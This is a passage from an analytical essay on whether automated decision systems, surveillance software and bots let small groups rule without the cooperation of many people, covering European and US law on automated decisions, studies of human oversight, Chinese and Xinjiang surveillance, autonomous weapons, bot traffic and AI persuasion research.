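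Critics have disputed how much this shows. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way only 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the original model explained very little of what the government did and was prone to underestimate ordinary citizens' influence. Gilens has replied that people who get what they want only when the rich want it too are benefiting from a coincidence, and could lose out whenever interests diverge. The size of the public's influence remains uncertain, but neither side thinks ordinary Americans were running the country in 1990.

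The baseline objection therefore refutes the claim that people once governed themselves and bots have stopped them. It is less effective against the more modest claim that bots have taken away people's power to refuse, appeal, leave or vote somebody out. If a bank manager refused a loan, the borrower could complain to head office or try another bank. A single vote almost never changes an election result, but voters together can remove a government, and ministers take account of that between elections. People can benefit from these powers every year even if they use them only a few times in their lives.

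Michels's critics found that such powers could survive in a large organisation. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) studied an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly defeated each other. Leaders still made most of the decisions, but the members could replace them. The exclusion premise would be true if software took away that kind of power. It did not do so in Australia, where voters removed the government in 2022 and its successor set up the royal commission into Robodebt, though this came years too late for people who had already paid false debts.

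### What European law protects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, is the best-known legal check on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a contract or consent permits automation, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

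A company might escape the rule by keeping a person nominally in charge, or by dividing the work so that one firm calculates a score and another decides. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed the second loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

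The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower might get an explanation from neither company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could deny that it had decided anything. The ruling matters to the concentration premise because it places responsibility on the company that sets the rule. Its effect still depends on how heavily a particular lender relies on the score, which is hard for the borrower to prove.

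The court went further in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of a credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people can calculate for themselves. That lets them find mistakes and improve their scores, but SCHUFA still chooses the criteria.

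Courts have also examined whether human involvement in a decision was more than nominal. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the case of drivers whom Uber had dismissed from its app after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the dismissals, but the court thought their part in most of them was little more than symbolic. It therefore treated the dismissals as automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers more information. The case shows Article 22 can work, but the drivers needed a union's support and years of litigation to use it.

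The law may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. People would keep the right to human intervention. The existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and national governments approve the change. Britain has already relaxed its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions if people can obtain human intervention and challenge the result, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

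The EU's AI Act would also require makers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that lenders and employers use, to design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations using these systems would have to assign competent staff to oversee them. An amending law has delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

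Formal rights are also of little use if nobody can get the evidence. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) argues that some Swedish public bodies use algorithms in ways that prevent journalists, courts and ombudsmen from scrutinizing their decisions. In Gothenburg in 2020, a program assigned children to schools by straight-line distance, ignoring the river that divides the city. The legal scholar Charlotta Kronblad, whose child was affected, took the city to court and lost. The court expected her to prove that the program was at fault, but the city had the code.

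### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in May 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The start date had already moved from February to June 2026 amid industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also dropped annual impact assessments. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

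Colorado's law goes further than the EU's in covering software that "materially influences" a decision, for instance by ranking candidates, so a company can't escape the law by having an employee approve the ranking. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe in plain language what part the software played. The consumer can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the software's answer.

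These requirements are sensible, but the exceptions are large. A company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it may be able to refuse because of cost, which is often why it automated the decision. The attorney general has until January 2027 to issue rules that clarify this. The law also doesn't require companies to correct scores or predictions, so an applicant can get a wrong income figure fixed but can't use this right to challenge a formula that gives income too much weight. Software that companies use to comply with economic sanctions is exempt, so the law wouldn't help someone in the position of the judges who lost their bank cards.

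Consumers can't sue under the new law, though they keep their rights under older laws, including those against discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he or she must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers lending, hiring, housing and schools in a state of about six million people.

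California has mostly regulated software that makes decisions without a human. Its privacy agency's rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management in October 2025, but in 2026 the state banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a ban protects an employee only to the extent that the manager who makes the final decision examines the case.

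All these laws concern decisions about people. They might have helped Ana challenge the city's ranking of her application, but none would have given her back her seat on the tenants' committee.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Many of these protections rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 policies that prescribe human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. It concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, a promise of oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable and let the agency that chose it shift the blame to the employee who approved its results.

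Later experiments mostly support his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. The participants were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The pressure of a real job, which an experiment can't reproduce, may make oversight worse. For example, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused.

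People don't defer to software in every setting. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments with members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whichever source it came from. The civil servants weren't, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary of doing so.

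The best evidence for human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault caused the software to miscalculate some families' risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the miscalculated scores, even though they didn't know about the fault. Unlike a reviewer who receives only the program's output, they had other information with which to judge the score, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history.

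Reviewers can also make good decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the remaining 10% did better.

A small calculation shows why this happens so easily. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 500 out of 10,000 applicants and decides the other 9,500 cases correctly. Reviewers check every case, catch 40% of the wrong refusals and reverse 3% of the correct decisions. They correct 200 errors but introduce 285, so the total rises from 500 to 585. Reviewing only on request would avoid most of the new errors. But if one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asked for a review, and reviewers still caught 40% of the errors, they would help 20 people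 and leave 480 wrongly refused.

A right to review still gives a person with unusual circumstances a chance to explain them, and a run of successful appeals can expose a bad rule. But review is a poor defence against the people who set the rule, because reviewers usually work for them and decide one case at a time.

Green proposes checking the system before anyone uses it. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. The public could then approve or reject the rule, as well as protest against its results. This would work only if the agency described the rule honestly, which the officials who drafted Robodebt's cabinet paper failed to do.

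## Whether rulers could do without the cooperation of many people

Courts, appeals and elections protect people only if officials obey the results. A ruling group that ignored them would still need people to collect taxes, guard prisons and break up protests, and some of those people might refuse. The independence premise is that the group could stay in power without many people's willing help. China is a better test of this premise than Australia or the United States, because its government has spent heavily on surveillance and doesn't answer to voters or independent courts.

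### Why the few have needed the many

Around 1550 Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman, asked why thousands of people obey one man who is often no stronger than they are. In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* he answered that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands that his subjects lend him, so he would fall if they stopped serving him. La Boétie thought they seldom stop because a great many of them have something to lose. Five or six people profit directly from the tyrant, 600 profit under them, 6,000 under those, and many more below them.

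In a 1741 essay, the philosopher David Hume observed that the governed always outnumber their governors, who therefore have "nothing to support them but opinion". But he added that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals as long as he kept the loyalty of his soldiers. On this view, a ruler needs the goodwill of a group much smaller than the whole population.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed the idea into a theory of protest. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) he argued that a ruler's money, information, skilled staff and police all depend on people who could withhold them, and he listed 198 methods of nonviolent action. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out that refusing to cooperate puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler needs that cooperation. A government that wants a group's land, or wants the group gone, loses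 little when the group stops working. The group has to win over the soldiers and taxpayers the government does need.

Refusing to cooperate has still often worked. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones, and that defections by soldiers and police made success more likely. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that the success rate for nonviolent campaigns had fallen below 34% since 2010. Digital surveillance may be one reason, but campaigns had also become smaller and relied more on street marches, so the decline alone is weak evidence about the effect of software.

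### Winning coalitions and the price of loyalty

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2003) make Hume's point more precise. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader, who could therefore hope to share in the rewards. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be millions of party members, and the winning coalition may be a few hundred officials and generals. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is enough voters to win.

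A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and well-paid posts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. If a leader divides $1 billion among 1,000 supporters, each gets $1 million, which buys a lot of loyalty. If the same money is divided among 10 million supporters, each gets $100, and new hospitals would probably please them more. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will neglect the public. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the book's statistical support disappears when the analysis properly controls for democracy, so it is safer to use the theory as a way of reasoning than to treat it as an established law.

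A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning applies to automation. It counts everyone who helps the ruler as part of the coalition, although in practice a ruler can easily replace an individual clerk or constable. The ruler has revenue of 100 and needs 1,000 helpers, each of whom will desert if paid less than 0.15.

| | People | Programs | Total bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
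| No automation | 1,000 at 0.15 | none | 150 | Ruler falls |
| Software replaces half | 500 at 0.15 | 500 at 0.02 | 85 | Ruler survives |
| The other half demand more | 500 at 0.20 | 500 at 0.02 | 110 | Ruler falls |

The ruler only needs to replace 385 of the 1,000 helpers to bring the bill below 100. But the 500 people in the second row may realise that he can't rule without them. After paying for the programs he has 90 left, or 0.18 for each of them, so he falls if they all insist on more than that. The more he automates, the more each remaining person can demand. If only ten were left, each could demand up to about 8, more than fifty times the original wage.

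This assumes that the ruler can't replace the people who remain. If he can, selectorate theory gives the opposite result. A supporter who deserts to a rival can't be sure that the rival will keep him. In the simplest version, his chance of being kept is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a selectorate of 10,000, that is 10% when the coalition has 1,000 members and 5% when it has 500. Halving the coalition therefore makes its members more loyal and lets the ruler pay them less. So automation strengthens a ruler if he can replace his remaining helpers, but leaves him dependent on any he can't replace.

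The illustration also assumes that revenue stays fixed. With software the ruler needs 85, so he would still lose power if a strike or tax boycott cut his revenue by more than 15%. Rulers who get their revenue from oil are less exposed to this, because oil fields need few workers. Narrow software has not let whole economies run with so few workers, and that would probably take general AI.

### Surveillance, arrests and protest in China

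A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from moderate critics has a reason to spend money on both. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that this is why many dictatorships provide welfare and other public goods, which keep moderates from joining the committed opponents but don't win over the opponents themselves. Surveillance identifies the committed opponents, so the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

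Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties, which pay for police and welfare from their own budgets. The first phase of the Golden Shield Project, a national police system, linked databases of residents to internet monitoring and to identity-card scanners in hotels and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups.

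Counties with the completed system increased spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than the others, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare and agricultural spending grew less. The shortfall in spending on the public was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, which suggests that the counties weren't just limiting welfare to pay for police.

The second phase added street cameras, which the government tried out in 660 counties and districts. From a database of political prisoners, Xu counted 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties averaged only 0.13 detentions a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, almost doubling the number. Such records miss many cases, though comparing changes within the same counties reduces the problem. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may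 already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

These findings support only part of the independence premise. Local governments with better information did less to earn the public's goodwill, as a ruler who needs fewer supporters might. But they spent more on police and courts, not counting the cost of the surveillance system, which the central government mostly paid. The databases identified people to arrest, but officers still had to make the arrests. Xu also expects surveillance to make dictators less reliant on soldiers and so less exposed to military coups, but did not test this.

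Facial recognition may save more labour. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Police forces bought more facial-recognition software in the three months after local unrest. This makes it hard to measure whether the software works, because places with more of it had more unrest to begin with.

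Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and visibility helped to predict whether unrest would break out in a given prefecture. They checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the software cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both software and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the police, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments.

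Police forces also hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying the software, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the best direct evidence that narrow AI can replace some of a ruler's helpers, but it covers only new recruits, so it doesn't show that the forces shrank. Because the purchases, unlike the weather, were under people's control, some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe that China's political stability has so far rested mainly on AI. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although it also had economic and medical reasons to do so.

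The technology may also become cheaper as governments buy more of it. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest were producing about 49% more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. They were also three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments could then buy surveillance software instead of developing it.

### The people behind Xinjiang's policing platform

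Surveillance has gone furthest in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects information about residents and flags some of them as suspicious. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use with the platform and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. The researchers couldn't log in or see the central system, but the code showed what officials had to record and investigate.

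Many of the rules are simple. The platform flags people who use a phone registered to somebody else, use more electricity than normal or leave their home area without police permission. The app treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious and lists avoiding the front door as a warning sign. It then tells officials to investigate. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), a leaked list from Aksu prefecture names more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had apparently flagged. Officials evaluated them before sending them to "political education" camps. By credible estimates, Xinjiang's camps held up to a million people.

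This required many staff. Zenz (2018) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives about figures that he and the China scholar James Leibold had compiled from job advertisements. Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs in the year after Chen Quanguo became its Communist Party secretary in August 2016, 13 times the annual average for 2009 to 2015. Most were for low-ranking assistant police, who patrolled the streets and staffed checkpoints and small new police stations. In the centres of large cities, these stations stood every 300 to 500 metres.

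By 2016, Urumqi, the regional capital, had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people to watch them around the clock, which meant at least 160 cameras for each person on duty. Software and recording can make such a ratio workable. But the city also divided its neighbourhoods into 6,281 zones, and an estimated 86,000 people helped to monitor them, or about 14 per zone. Zenz estimated that Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 residents in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. These estimates are based on advertised posts, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* notes that they leave out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force.

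Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that controlling something requires the ability to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. In Xinjiang, software did much of the sensing and some of the deciding. People did most of the intervening and also a lot of the sensing, since officials visited homes to ask the questions in the app. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen likewise describe surveillance in China more broadly as a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations.

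The government recruited many of its helpers from the people it was policing, much as La Boétie described tyrants using some of their subjects to control others. Assistant police in mainly Uyghur areas were paid about as much as those in the rest of Xinjiang, even though incomes in the Uyghur areas were much lower, so the jobs were relatively attractive. An academic who visited in 2018 saw many more Uyghur officers checking other Uyghurs' phones and identity cards.

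Software also made these helpers easier to control. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and their superiors can use it to assign work and check progress. One method on Sharp's list is disobeying when no supervisor is present, which is much harder if an officer has to enter the results of each visit in an app. A ruler can therefore depend less on his helpers' willingness without needing fewer of them. This is a weaker independence than the premise describes, but the evidence for it is better.

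### What China's social credit system does

Rogier Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, found a collection of projects much less unified than many people outside China imagine. Vincent Brussee, who later wrote a book about the system, likewise found no national score for individuals. The imagined system, in which software adjusts a single score for every citizen after each purchase or careless remark, would be strong evidence that a state could manage a whole population with few officials.

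The government's 2014 plan had several loosely related aims, including better credit records, more honest officials and stricter enforcement of business regulations. Much of the system consists of agencies sharing files and blacklists, and its main targets are companies. The best-known blacklist for individuals names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. A court adds the name, and booking systems then block that person from buying plane or high-speed train tickets.

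Some cities did experiment with points. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them for acts such as volunteering or breaking traffic rules, which local staff often recorded by hand. Sesame Credit, the scheme that foreign reporters most often confused with a national score, was a private company's voluntary programme that worked partly like a shop's loyalty card. In late 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing penalties that had no basis in law.

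The ticket ban is still a serious power. As with the sanctions on the International Criminal Court's judges, software applies one official decision wherever the person tries to buy something. The ban is evidence that software can exclude people, but not that a government could rule without courts and clerks.

### Drones and the soldier who refuses

Surveillance helps police arrest organisers one at a time. Once a crowd is too large to arrest, a ruler has to know whether armed people will attack it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The country's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers, and thousands of police and soldiers were waiting in the city. Nobody in authority ordered them to attack, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Armed machines could have removed any doubt about obedience, but somebody would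 still have had to order the attack.

In his 2013 TED talk on autonomous weapons, Suarez gave three reasons why armed forces would let machines choose their own targets. Drones record more video than people can watch, jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a government can deny responsibility for an anonymous machine. He called for a treaty to ban such weapons and for a secure identity code in every robot so the public could track it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but they had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

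His warning that such weapons would concentrate power rests on the claim that rulers began to share power when they came to need large armies. This claim is only partly convincing. In a related argument, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski wrote in 1954 that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had fought. But mass armies also served the tsars, Hitler and Stalin, and the United States has continued to hold elections since it ended the draft in 1973. Rulers' need for soldiers may help explain why people won political rights, but it doesn't follow that people will lose those rights when rulers no longer need soldiers.

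Remote-controlled weapons have not always needed fewer people than crewed ones. US Air Force officials told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2011 that it took at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, because mechanics had to maintain it and analysts had to study its video. An F-16 fighter mission took fewer than 100, though it was much shorter.

Small drones have reduced the number of people needed to do serious military damage. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases. American officials estimated that they hit about 20 military aircraft. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator, so the attack needed at least 117 people, which is still few for so much damage. The lorry drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying, which shows that people can give essential help without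 agreeing to. Software that steers a drone to its target after jamming cuts its link to the operator could let one person launch many drones.

Destroying aircraft is different from governing a city. Drones can't hold territory by themselves, which is partly why Ukraine had about 880,000 people in its armed forces that year, by Zelensky's count. A ruler also has to search houses, guard prisoners and keep workers at their jobs. Killing large numbers of taxpayers would reduce his revenue. Automated weapons would therefore help him more in an emergency such as Leipzig than in ordinary administration.

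They could still weaken an important protection, the chance that staff will refuse to take part, without greatly reducing the number of staff. A soldier facing a crowd knows what firing would mean, but a mechanic who charges a drone's battery may not know where the drone will later fire, so he has less reason to refuse and no obvious moment to do so.

### How small could the coalition become?

A sceptic can reasonably say that narrow systems have made police and officials more effective without replacing them. Xinjiang hired tens of thousands of people to act on what its software found. Xu recounts a simpler example from Venezuela. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, put the names into an easy-to-use program and distributed it to government offices. The list was powerful because so many officials were willing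 to use it. The earnings of the people it named later fell by 5%, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

The reply is that a ruler never needed everybody's help, and may now need less. Administrative work, like that automated in Robodebt, is easier to automate than the use of force. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition reduced police hiring. In the illustration, the ruler survived after replacing well under half of his helpers, so a small reduction in the number of helpers it needs could keep a government in power when it is close to losing control.

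This reply is sound, but it changes who the "few" are. Even Xinjiang's unusually large police force had only about one officer for every 209 residents, by Zenz's estimate. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would have about 239,000 police, and software that did half their work would leave about 120,000. A government might keep the loyalty of this tiny share of the population while ignoring almost everyone else. But 120,000 people are far too many to be a ruling group in Suarez's sense. They would have relatives among the ruled and grievances of their own, and the rulers would have to keep persuading or paying them.

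Relying on a smaller coalition also puts a ruler in more danger from its members. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. A ruler with no reason to fear the public may still be overthrown by the general who commands the drones. Such a coup threatens the ruler more than it threatens rule by a few, since it may put another small group in charge of the same machines.

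## Whether bots can win public consent

A ruler who depends on pay or fear has to keep supplying it, but people who think their rulers deserve to rule will cooperate for less. Hume thought even a tyrant's soldiers obeyed him because of what they believed. If a small group could use bots to shape public opinion, it would need fewer police and could rely more on those it kept. That would support the independence premise even if no machine guarded a prison or searched a house. But the bots would have to reach people and change their minds, and Suarez's talk dealt mainly with how many bots there were.

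### The forecast for 2010

Long Now's summary of Suarez's talk predicted that, at the growth rates of the time, bots would be "the majority users of the Net by 2010". It didn't define "users", and the forecast was either already true or badly wrong depending on whether they are measured by traffic or by number. The security company Symantec estimated that 89% of email in 2010 was spam, most of it sent by hijacked computers. But about two billion people were online that year, and nobody has shown that there were as many bots.

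Website traffic falls somewhere in between. Companies like Cloudflare sit between websites and their visitors, and requests for pages and images pass through their machines. Some bots identify themselves, such as Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, gives its name and comes from addresses that Google publishes. Companies like Cloudflare try to catch the others by looking for known signatures, or for clicks too fast and regular to be a person's. They miss some bots and mistake some people for bots. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, adds that no company sees the whole web and that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic.

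The longest series doesn't show the steady growth that the forecast assumed. Incapsula, a security company that became part of Imperva, put bots at 51% of website traffic in 2012 and 61.5% in 2013. Imperva's figure for 2019 was only 37%, though its methods and customers had changed. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives 51% for 2024 and 53% for 2025. Recent figures from other companies vary widely:

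| Company | Period | What it counted | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 2025 | Web traffic | 53% |
| Cloudflare | 2 December 2025 | Requests for web pages | 53% |
| Cloudflare | June 2026 | Web requests | 57.5% |
| DataDome | July 2025 to June 2026 | Requests to more than 75,000 customers' sites | 26.5% |

The December figure comes from *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025), and DataDome's comes from *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Help Net Security, 2026). All three companies sell protection against bots, so they gain when customers worry about bots. DataDome's figure is half the others, probably because its customers run different kinds of site. The sales incentive can't explain the difference, since all three companies share it.

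In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed humans in internet traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history" (HotHardware, *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans*, 2026). This is doubtful, because Belson found in Cloudflare's own data that bots other than AI crawlers already made half of all requests for web pages at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. The two counts may cover different kinds of request, however. In August 2026, Cloudflare's finance chief predicted that bots could generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people (TechSpot, *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"*, 2026). Like the 2008 forecast, this one should be treated cautiously, and Cloudflare would profit if customers believed it.

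Bots can make up a larger share of web requests than of web users, because one program can make many requests. Googlebot, one company's program, made 4.5% of the page requests that Cloudflare handled in 2025. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), the engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research assistant can set off about 20 searches. Suppose 100 people each open ten pages, half of them also ask an assistant a question that makes it fetch 20 more, and a search crawler copies another 500. Bots then make 1,500 of the 2,500 requests, or 60%, although there are 100 people and only 51 programs, 50 of which are each fetching pages for one of those people.

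The forecast was therefore wrong about users and, by some counts, right about web requests, though a few years late. Either way, it has little to do with public consent. Of the malicious bot traffic that DataDome recorded, 70.9% was scraping, the automatic copying of a site's content, which can cost a shop money but isn't meant to persuade anyone.

### From a fake account to a changed mind

The bots that might affect opinion are automated social media accounts, which are a small part of bot traffic. An operator creates or buys accounts and gives them names, photographs and a history of harmless posts. A program or a team of employees then controls what they post and when. The accounts like and repost one another's messages so that the platform's ranking software treats them as popular and shows them to real people. Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike, so operators vary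 the wording and timing of the posts.

Narrow software can do most of the tasks involved in winning public consent. A program can repost a slogan from 5,000 accounts without understanding it, but can't answer a sceptic who replies.

Putting a message in someone's feed also doesn't by itself influence them. The person has to notice the message and come to believe something they didn't believe before, and the new belief has to last despite everything else they hear. An operator can easily count how many people received a message, so both propagandists and those who warn about them tend to quote that number. Finding out whether anyone changed their mind requires following the same people over time.

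### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the best-known case in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and again after the election. With the respondents' permission, the researchers collected the posts of every account the respondents followed. They then searched these 1.2 billion posts for accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns.

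About 63% of the users had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which would be about 32 million people across the country, but 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% for 98%. On the study's figures, roughly 15 people had more than 30,000 Russian posts each in their feeds over eight months, while the least exposed 90% averaged about ten. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

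Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after exposure and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

The result for votes is less conclusive. The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, but the 90% interval ran from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Michigan by 0.23 points and Wisconsin by 0.77, so the interval alone can't rule out an effect that mattered in the closest states. Such an effect is unlikely, though, because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter and the most exposed users were the least likely to need persuading.

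The researchers acknowledge that they studied only posts on Twitter, not other platforms or the hacking of politicians' emails. They knew what was in people's feeds but not what people read, and they hadn't assigned exposure at random, so they can't be sure about cause and effect. They also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the result. People ran many of the fake accounts, so the study is only indirect evidence about bots.

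A foreign campaign also has to compete with a country's own news and politicians. A government that controls the news at home has much less competition and may not need to change anyone's mind. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts* (2017) that the Chinese government wrote about 448 million posts a year in the names of ordinary people. The posts rarely argued with critics. Most praised the country or changed the subject, often when protest seemed likely. That may be enough for a ruler who needs to prevent protest more than he needs public approval. But government employees wrote nearly all the posts, so this method needed many people, at least before software could write convincingly.

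### Chatbots against champion debaters

Language models have changed that, and they can also hold a conversation, which the older bots could not. The best evidence of how well they persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and its revised version reports four experiments with 6,923 people.

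In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a program. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

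| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
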